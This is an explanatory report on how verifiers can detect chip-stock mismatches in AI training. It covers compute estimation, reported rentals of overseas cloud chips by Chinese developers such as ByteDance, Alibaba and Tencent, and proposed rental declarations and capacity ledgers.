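# Rented overseas cloud compute as an explanation for chip-stock mismatches

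## Chip-stock mismatches and the explanations for them

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, which are chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic. A given number of chips can do only so much arithmetic in a given time, so an outsider who can estimate how much arithmetic went into training a model can also estimate how many chips its developer needed. A government or inspectorate (a "verifier") can use this estimate to test the list of chips that a developer or state has reported to it (the "declared stock"). If the chips on the list could not have trained the model in the time available, the shortfall is a chip-stock mismatch.

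The missing chips may be undeclared and in the developer's own country, or they may be in another country, where the developer rented them. Journalists have reported that several Chinese companies have rented chips in Southeast Asia.

### How many chips a training run needs

The basic relation is a single division:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

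- Training FLOP is the total number of floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications, that the training run performed.
- Peak FLOP per second is the manufacturer's figure for how many of these operations one chip can perform each second under ideal conditions.
- Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chips achieved in practice, after delays in memory, networks and software.
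- Seconds of training is the time from the start of the run to its end.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to its database of AI models, includes the example of ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image model. OpenAI trained it for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. 100 V100s could have done the job in 25 days, or 25 of them in 100 days. Because a developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, a stock that looks far too small for a three-month run may be large enough for a year-long one.

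The answer is always a range, because every input is somewhat uncertain. Processors fall short of their advertised peak speed even on easy work. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on training with supercomputers, reports a test in which single processors only multiplied large matrices, which is about the easiest task for them. The processor reached 90% of its advertised peak on the US machine Perlmutter and 65% on Frontier. Utilisation is lower in real training runs. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large runs, and Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on Nvidia's H100 chips, a figure that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses for its own estimates. The peak also depends on the number format, since a chip performs more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. For one older model, MedBERT, Epoch AI reckons that not knowing such details could shift the estimate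 by a factor of four.

Training FLOP is usually the hardest input to determine. For most language models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. A developer that releases its model for download reveals the number of parameters but may not disclose the amount of training data. If neither figure is available, Epoch AI estimates the training compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute it knows.

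Some of Epoch AI's techniques would be circular if a verifier used them. One multiplies the developer's number of chips by its training time, but here the number of chips is what the verifier is trying to establish. Another adjusts the benchmark estimate using whatever is known about the developer's computing resources. This is sensible for a database, but a verifier who did it would let the declaration influence the figure meant to test it.

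Epoch AI gives each estimate a 90% range, which extends a factor of 3 either way for estimates it labels "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Whether there is a mismatch depends on these margins. If the central estimate implies five times the declared stock, a threefold margin puts the low end of the range at 1.7 times the stock, which is still a shortfall. The low end falls to half the stock with a tenfold margin, so there may be no shortfall to explain.

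Comparing the formula's result with the full list of chips can also miss real shortfalls. The formula covers only the training run, but the same chips may have spent part of the period processing users' queries or running experiments, which would leave less of the listed stock available for training.

### Three explanations

If even the low end of the range exceeds the declared stock, there are three possible explanations. The developer rented capacity overseas, it used undeclared hardware at home, or somebody made an error in the estimate or the declaration.

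Renting compute is common in the AI industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data project on who holds the world's AI chips, warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The same document puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a unit that rates each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Comparing OpenAI's models with the chips it owned would therefore show an enormous shortfall, even though no chips were hidden.

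Chinese developers have an extra reason to rent, since the United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. How much they rent is unclear. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the low end is more likely. The top figure is a ceiling because it counts nearly all the compute that was commercially available to rent.

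Undeclared hardware is also a serious possibility. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Smuggled chips are not necessarily undeclared, since a state could list them if it were willing to admit where they came from, and a state could also leave domestically made chips off its list. But King's likelier figure for rented chips is almost the same as Epoch AI's median for smuggled ones. Both figures are uncertain, and because they are national totals, a verifier can infer little from them about any one developer. They give the verifier no reason to assume one explanation and treat the other as far-fetched.

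Either side of the comparison can be wrong. A developer with unusually efficient methods gets high benchmark scores from little compute, so an estimate based on those scores will overstate how many chips it had. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but that helps less when the developer has just found a new method.

A plain count of declared chips can mislead badly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. Their combined arithmetic power equals that of only about 224,000 H100s. A verifier who counted each H20 as an H100 would overstate the stock's computing power nearly sevenfold and could overlook a real mismatch. A list that is accurate today may also omit chips that the developer used last year and has since sold.

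All three explanations can be true of the same model. A developer might do half of a run on a rented cluster and half on undeclared chips at home, while the estimate is too high by a third. Proof of a rental therefore does little to explain the mismatch until someone checks that the rental was large enough to fill the gap.

### Ways to use chips in another country

"Renting abroad" covers several arrangements, some of which are not really renting. They differ in who owns the chips, who operates them and who uses them.

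| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cloud | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Many customers in turn, the developer among them |
| Reserved cluster | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | The developer alone, for the length of the contract |
| Bare-metal rental | Cloud provider | The provider maintains the machines; the developer installs and runs the software | The developer |
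| Lease of a whole data centre | Usually the data-centre or cloud company | Usually the same company | The developer, as sole or main tenant |
| Developer's own servers in a foreign facility | The developer | The developer; the facility supplies space, power and cooling | The developer |
| Foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary, or a provider from which it rents | The subsidiary or that provider | The subsidiary, or the parent company working remotely |

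The rental categories overlap, since a reserved cluster can also be bare metal. Large developers mostly use reserved clusters. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's upcoming capacity on contracts of five to seven years. A cluster rented for that long is about as dependable as an owned one.

Companies lease whole data centres on a very large scale. Amazon's campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or predominant user. According to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, Chinese companies typically lease data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate.

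Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms can access Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia either by buying computing power or by installing their own server cabinets. US law treats the two differently. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US export-control agency, confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when they are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that this applies to subsidiaries wherever they operate. A Chinese developer therefore needed a licence to install its own Nvidia servers in Malaysia, even if it bought them through a subsidiary in Singapore. It could rent identical servers in the same building without a licence, at least until a US rule of November 2026 extended licensing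 to chips for data centres that supply such companies with significant computing power.

The arrangements also affect what a declaration should contain. If a state must declare only the chips on its territory, nothing in the table belongs on its list. If it must also declare chips its developers control, the list should include the developers' own servers abroad and probably a subsidiary's. Whether a cluster reserved for seven years counts is arguable, so whoever drafts the declaration should ideally settle that beforehand.

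### Declarations, and what stands in for them today

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force requires states to declare their AI chip stocks to an international verifier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such declarations and sets out a scheme in which states would bring most existing chips under control by declaring them on joining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also check declared clusters against the sales records of chipmakers and distributors.

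There are practical reasons to declare chips rather than buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. Some data centres also run classified government networks that no state would readily open to inspectors.

Diplomacy between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, has not addressed chip stocks. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

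Anyone looking for a mismatch now has to rely on substitutes. Company statements are the most direct, but Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that many developers do not name the hardware they trained on. Export licences are firmer evidence, since a government issues them and can attach conditions. For example, a US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 makes licences to export certain chips to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. But licences cover only lawful exports, so they leave out smuggled chips and chips that China makes itself.

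Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Analysts can therefore say roughly how many chips a country has, but much less about where they are or who used them at a given time. Anyone who alleges a mismatch today is comparing two estimates, so the result carries the uncertainty of both.

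### Why the distinction matters

Renting overseas compute may break no rule. In May 2026, Tan described these rentals as perfectly legal under US law and not clandestine. Even under the newer licensing rule, the host state (the country where the rented chips are located) could declare them all. The world total would then be complete, and only the user's name would be missing. By contrast, undeclared hardware would put the developer's state in breach of its declaration, and the chips would be missing from every country's total.

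The remedies also differ. A host state can end a contract or cut the power to a rented cluster, but hidden chips remain under the control of the state that hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that enough hidden chips together could directly violate an agreement.

A verifier who treats every mismatch as concealment will accuse developers that only rented compute, but accepting rental as an explanation without proof gives any state with chips to hide an easy excuse. Rental claims are hard to refute from public information because, as far as King knows, cloud providers don't tell the public or the US government how much compute Chinese customers rent.

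## What is known about Chinese developers training on chips rented abroad

The first reports of Chinese companies renting advanced Nvidia chips concerned American cloud providers. The news site The Information found that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in the US, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*. *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, by The Information's Osawa and Holmes, described Google and Microsoft offering Chinese firms Nvidia servers in data centres outside China.

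Reports since 2025 mostly concern Southeast Asia, and the largest cases involve tens of thousands of chips. Most of the important claims come from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. Company statements, business filings and trade figures support parts of the reporting.

### Training data flown to Malaysia

One case is known in unusual detail, although the developer's name is not public. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia's standard training servers hold eight chips each, so the team may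 have had about 2,400 chips, but Huang and Lin don't say how many there were or which chips they were.

The engineers carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Before the trip, their colleagues in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program, since large changes would be hard to make once the data had left. The team later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

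The company had used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began stricter audits of who was using the chips. Late that year the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent, so anyone who looked up the customer's name would have found a Malaysian firm.

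A corporate registry document supports this last part of the account, but the rest, including the training, is based on what people involved in the project said. Huang and Lin also reported that a Beijing technology firm had taken over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia, which the data centre had intended for an American cloud company. They did not say what the firm used the servers for.

Malaysia's trade ministry said on 18 June 2025 that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It added that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry said that it required Chinese companies to obey local law and opposed pressure on other countries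 to limit their cooperation with China. Neither government disputed that the engineers had made the trip.

Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, has described the same method in general terms. He told Asia Times that US rules restrict shipments of chips but leave a Chinese company free to send its data abroad, train a model there and "import it back". He is well placed to know, because he also sits on the board of DayOne, a former GDS subsidiary with data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. But he was explaining what the rules allow, and he did not identify a customer that had done it.

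### Alibaba and ByteDance, and the contrary case of DeepSeek

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that two much larger developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The version in The Irish Times attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the matter, who said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government moved to restrict sales of the weakened H20 chip to China. A data-centre operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" for companies that needed the best chips and wanted to stay within the law.

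This is the most important report for explaining a chip-stock mismatch, because Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao models were among the best in the world at the time. However, it omits the number of chips, the data centres and the model versions. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Chinese law bars companies from moving private data out of the country. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that a developer who customises a model with a Chinese client's data therefore has to do that training in China. A developer might train its main model in Malaysia and then adapt it at home. Some of the computing behind the finished product would then have come from domestic chips, even if the claim that the developer rented chips abroad was true.

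DeepSeek was an exception. People with knowledge of the company told the Financial Times that it trained in China, on a large stock of Nvidia chips it had collected before the US export bans took effect. It was also working with Huawei to develop Chinese AI chips, and Huawei had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou.

A month later The Information gave a different account of where DeepSeek's chips came from. It reported that the company had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled overseas and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that the account "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond.

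Both accounts place DeepSeek's chips in China, so Alibaba and ByteDance's renting of chips abroad is poor evidence about DeepSeek. A verifier who finds a chip-stock mismatch at DeepSeek should first examine hardware in China.

### ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud

The largest single cluster in these reports was still a plan when journalists learned of it. On 12 March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total. Aolani would get the servers from Aivres, which assembles them, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's summary of the report, *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*.

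An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was then operating about $100 million of hardware, 4% of the planned amount. The plan works out at about $69,000 a chip, and at that price $100 million would buy around 1,400.

Later articles have garbled these figures. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) presents the plan as a finished deployment and calls the 500 systems "500 GPUs", which it then says comprise 36,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster* identifies the systems as NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips each, so 500 of them hold 36,000. The $2.5 billion is the price of the hardware, not the rent ByteDance would pay. Aolani would own and operate the cluster.

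Tanna and Christy of Reuters, summarizing the Journal's report, wrote that ByteDance planned to use the chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide. Only part of the cluster might therefore be available for training. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and ByteDance did not immediately respond. Aolani told Reuters that it complied with all export rules and aimed to serve several companies in Asia and elsewhere.

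Nvidia defended such arrangements in a statement to Wccftech, reported in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. It said that the export rules allow companies to build and operate clouds outside the controlled countries, and that Nvidia vets every cloud partner before supplying it. Neither company denied that the plan existed.

ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's figure that one B200 has the arithmetic power of about 2.5 H100s. By that measure, Aolani's full cluster would equal 90,000 H100s if everything were installed. The hardware Aolani was running in March might have equaled about 3,600. A verifier who credited ByteDance with the planned cluster for a model trained that winter could overstate its rented capacity by a factor of 25.

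### Indonesia and Japan

ByteDance was also in talks about more chips in Indonesia, according to The Decoder. Another Chinese company, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, was already remotely using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Tan, who cites the report, writes that INF Tech was training AI systems for financial and scientific applications.

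Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust an existing one with further training), but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. A specialised model for finance or science can be much smaller than a frontier model, so the rented chips could still have supplied most or all of the computing for what INF Tech was building.

Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, has made bigger deals. Tan reports that in December 2025 it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. This comes to $80,000 a chip, more than the hardware cost per chip in the Aolani plan. Tencent had probably committed to several years of use, since that is too much to pay to rent a chip for one training run. Tan does not say how Tencent would divide the chips between training and other work.

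A year later the Financial Times reported that another provider, the British company Nscale, had about $3 billion of AI compute leasing deals with Chinese firms, including ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent was to get access to 6,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The site labelled the news a rumour and relied only on the Financial Times story, which cited unnamed sources.

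At least eleven Chinese state-linked entities have also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, according to Tan. Some of these attempts may have failed.

### The rush to reserve capacity in November 2026

By late 2026 Chinese companies had reason to fear that overseas capacity would become harder to get. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the US Commerce Department regulate remote use of restricted chips, had passed the House of Representatives in January by 369 to 22 and was waiting in the Senate. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then made stricter controls look more likely.

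Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure chips abroad before that happened. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) carries the report, dated 12 November. It describes intentions more than deals:

- A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in overseas Nvidia capacity. The sources would not name it.
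- Some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving chips.
- Smaller AI labs were considering similar steps, including approaches to the big providers in Southeast Asia.

None of this shows that anyone signed a contract, and a company that did sign in November may still be waiting for chips. After the US government tightened its rules later that month, Nvidia told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The rush is therefore weak evidence about models released in 2026.

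Two of the Reuters sources also said that traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted chips because buyers expected a crackdown on smuggling. So the same fear led some companies to rent compute abroad and others to buy chips on the grey market.

### Estimates of the total

The available estimates of how much Chinese companies rent overseas use very different methods, and each could be far out.

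King calculated the ceiling of 9 million H100-equivalents by subtracting from the roughly 20 million that chip companies sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud service left about 16 million, and removing the computing power set aside for leading US labs left about 11 million. King then sorted through a leftover category of buyers, which reduced the total to about 9 million.

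King based the floor of 670,000 on deals that journalists and companies had reported. Any deals that have stayed secret would make this figure too low. It could also be too high, because some reported deals, such as ByteDance's with Aolani, are for chips that were not yet running.

ChinaTalk's median is higher, at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a range the analyst considers plausible, then adds the values up. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

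The inputs to ChinaTalk's simulation included Chinese companies' dedicated clusters abroad. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with Oracle. ChinaTalk also used ranges, based on tender documents and news reports, for Alibaba's and Tencent's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. The range for INF Tech was narrow because its number of chips was known. The simulation then multiplied the total by a factor, necessarily a guess, to allow for undiscovered clusters.

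King points out that the two estimates are similar. Their similarity is weaker support than it seems, because both depend heavily on press reports about the same clusters. If reporters mistook plans for working hardware, both estimates would be too high.

A second ChinaTalk analysis worked from demand instead, estimating how much computing power China would need to train its models and serve their users. ChinaTalk did the two analyses separately and reached nearly the same estimate of China's total computing power, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But they agree only on the total, and rented chips account for just a little over a third of it. The demand-side estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that about 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. Changing that figure by one percentage point moves the result by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents.

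Market revenue offers a rough check on these numbers. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, puts the market for computing-centre services in the main parts of Southeast Asia at $8.7 billion in 2025. According to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*, Chinese companies account for about 30% of demand from the biggest cloud and platform companies in East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China. If they also paid 30% of the $8.7 billion, and used 670,000 H100-equivalents in the region all year, they would have paid about 44 cents an hour for each one, which is implausibly cheap. The two market figures cover different areas and kinds of service, but the result suggests that much of King's 670,000 was outside Southeast Asia or was not yet running in 2025.

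ChinaTalk doubts that the rented chips are very useful for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection seems mistaken for a single large cluster, because the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the same building, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and check on progress. The engineers with the hard drives avoided the slow connection by carrying their data over by plane. Latency would matter more if a developer spread one run over small clusters in several countries.

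### Training, inference and unused capacity

Rented chips can explain a mismatch only if they were running before the model was finished and the developer used them for training. Many of the reported deals do not meet both conditions, or it is unclear whether they do.

| Developer | Provider and country | Chips | Stage when reported | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Unnamed data centre, Malaysia | About 300 servers | In use, March 2025 | Training |
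| Alibaba and ByteDance | Non-Chinese owners, Southeast Asia | No figure | In use, November 2025 | Training |
| INF Tech | Indonesian data centre | About 2,300 Blackwells | In use, November 2025 | Training for finance and science |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | Agreed, December 2025 | Access to computing power |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Planned, March 2026 | Research and customer demand |
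| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | Access still to come, December 2026 | Access to computing power |

The reports that clearly describe training either involve a few thousand chips or give no number. The largest quantities are in deals that were still planned or whose purpose was unclear.

Several people in the data-centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on a compromise known as "train abroad, infer at home". Inference, the work of answering users' requests, can run on weaker chips, so companies do it in China and save the powerful chips overseas for training, according to Caijing's August 2026 article on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian computing power, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*.

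The Financial Times reported that Chinese companies also use Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers outside China. The Chinese lab Moonshot looked for chips in Europe mainly for inference, but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A verifier who assumed that every rented chip was used for training would overestimate how much of a shortfall rented chips could explain.

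### How strong the evidence is

The claims about training come almost entirely from unnamed people. Some had direct knowledge, and the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported similar findings about different companies. But outsiders can't question these sources, and some may have something to gain from what they say. For example, a data-centre operator benefits if customers believe everyone else is already renting.

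Company statements are easier to judge. The most informative came from Martin Lau, Tencent's president, who told investors in November 2026 that the new US restrictions would limit the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies and slow their next AI models. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remark from a New York Times investigation. Lau had little reason to exaggerate bad news to shareholders. His remark strongly suggests that Chinese developers depended on foreign capacity, but he was speaking about the industry and did not say where Tencent had trained any model.

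Filings provide hard evidence of ownership and financing. Singapore business records reviewed by Reuters show that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the cloud provider Megaspeed, but not whether Alibaba trained anything on Speedmatrix's machines. The New York Times used investment filings, trade records and industry data to study 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. A data centre can fall into this broad category without any Chinese developer training models there.

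The figures below show that the hardware reached Malaysia, but not who used it. Taiwan's trade agency recorded $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors going to Malaysia in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, as Huang and Lin reported. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 15% in late 2023 to about 22%, according to Caijing, but more than 99% of the chips billed there went elsewhere, so the share doesn't measure how many chips Singapore received. Caijing also cites a rise in Johor's contracted data-centre capacity from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, though some of the buildings may not exist yet.

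Because smuggling is illegal, prosecutors sometimes set out the details in court, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments among its sources. Legal rentals produce no such documents. Even the US government seems to have lacked a full picture. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that in August 2026 US export-control enforcers were still listing the countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely.

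The evidence leaves little doubt that Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad on a large scale and that some of them train models there. If Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent said it had trained a model on rented chips, the claim would be believable but unproven, because no report links a particular version of Qwen, Doubao or any Tencent model to a particular cluster and period of use. The closest to such a link is a White House adviser's allegation that Moonshot trained its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

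## Turning a rental claim into figures that can be tested

"We rented it" is too vague for a verifier to test, because it could refer to any cluster in any country. Once the developer names the cluster and the dates, the verifier can check whether the claim is false. If the size of the rental is known, there should be evidence of chips in a particular building, electricity use there and a bill for a roughly predictable amount.

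A hypothetical Chinese developer releases a model in October 2026, and a verifier estimates that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier assumes a 90-day run at 35% utilisation, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Each chip would have done about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations during the run, so the developer needed about 11,000 H100-equivalents. China has declared 6,000 for this developer, which says it rented the other 5,000 or so in Malaysia.

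### What a rental declaration should contain

The verifier needs eight items from the developer:

| Item | Entry in the example | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A Singapore company that rents out AI chips | Whether the provider confirms the contract |
| Site | A named data centre in Johor, Malaysia | Whether the building could hold and power the chips |
| Chip type and number | 5,000 H100s | Whether that many were there |
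| Dates | 1 July to 28 September 2026 | Whether the chips were running before the model was finished |
| Chip-hours | 10.8 million | Whether the total fits the chips and dates |
| Price | $30 million | Whether the rate was normal at the time |
| Contracting company | A subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur | Whether its chain of ownership leads to the developer |
| Training stage | Pretraining, shared with the chips in China | Whether that stage needed so much computing |

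A chip-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, so 5,000 chips allocated for 90 days come to 10.8 million chip-hours. The same total could come from 10,000 chips over 45 days, but they would draw twice the power and need twice the space. The total also depends on the chip type. One Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 2,000 of them could have filled the gap over 90 days with 4.3 million chip-hours.

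The list includes the contracting company because outsiders may not recognize its name. For example, the company that flew its training data to Malaysia had rented through a local firm.

Whether the rented cluster explains the gap depends partly on which stage of training it was used for, which a developer may prefer to leave vague. The missing chips represent about 45% of the run's arithmetic, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning normally takes far less, so using the cluster only for fine-tuning would explain little of the gap. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of data, could use that much. But if the two sites worked on it at the same time, they had to exchange data throughout the run, and the developer should be able to explain how. If they took turns, 90 days each, the run lasted 180 days, which is longer than the 165 days the 6,000 chips in China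 would have needed to finish it alone.

States already declare chemical weapons in this sort of detail. *A. Declarations*, published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, is part of the convention's verification rules. It requires the name and coordinates of each storage site, a site diagram and an inventory. For past transfers, a state must give the dates, the supplying and receiving countries and, as precisely as possible, where the items are now.

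### The bill and the electricity

In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the rental price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. At those prices, 10.8 million chip-hours would cost $30–38 million.

The verifier should use rental prices from when the developer signed the contract, because prices change a lot. Epoch AI says that one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. By April 2026 they were rising again, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase. A developer that had locked in $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's median estimate of what Anthropic effectively paid in 2024, would owe only $21 million for the same work. This genuine bill would look too small if the verifier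 compared it with the October 2026 prices.

The implied hourly price also depends on the length of the contract. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan, which Tan described for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), comes to $3.04 per chip-hour over three years or $1.83 over five. Judging whether Tencent paid a normal rate requires knowing how long the contract lasts.

Epoch AI puts electricity use at 1,453 watts per H100, including its share of the surrounding computing equipment, so 5,000 chips would draw about 7 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7, bringing the facility's draw for this customer to 8–12 megawatts. If the facility's grid connection supplies only 4 megawatts, the claim is false. The test is much weaker at a campus that uses hundreds of megawatts, since other tenants could account for the load.

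Even genuine figures won't agree exactly. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its power use and from its cloud spending. The two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the spending estimate was about 32% higher than the power estimate. The gap is wider for Anthropic, which reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of the year, as implied by a leaked OpenAI memo. Epoch AI suggests several ordinary reasons, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. A rental bill that differs by a third from what the claimed compute should cost is therefore not a sign of deceit, but a threefold difference needs explaining.

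### The capacity ledger

The rented chips go into a simple account of what the developer could use:

capacity available = declared domestic stock + capacity rented abroad − domestic capacity rented out to others

Every term must cover the same period and use the same unit. In the example, 6,000 + 5,000 − 0 gives 11,000 H100-equivalents, just enough for the run. If the developer had rented 1,000 of its chips in China to another company during those 90 days, it would have been about 1,000 short. Epoch AI makes the same subtraction for Google DeepMind, leaving out the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. The result is an upper limit, since some of the remaining chips may have been used to answer users' requests.

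Nuclear inspectors keep a similar account. *Material unaccounted for*, a US Department of Energy glossary entry, describes the method, drawing on international safeguards rules. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with the closing stock. If the material is made up of separate items, the difference should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result, even though it may be a bookkeeping mistake. Some difference is normal for bulk material because nobody can measure it perfectly.

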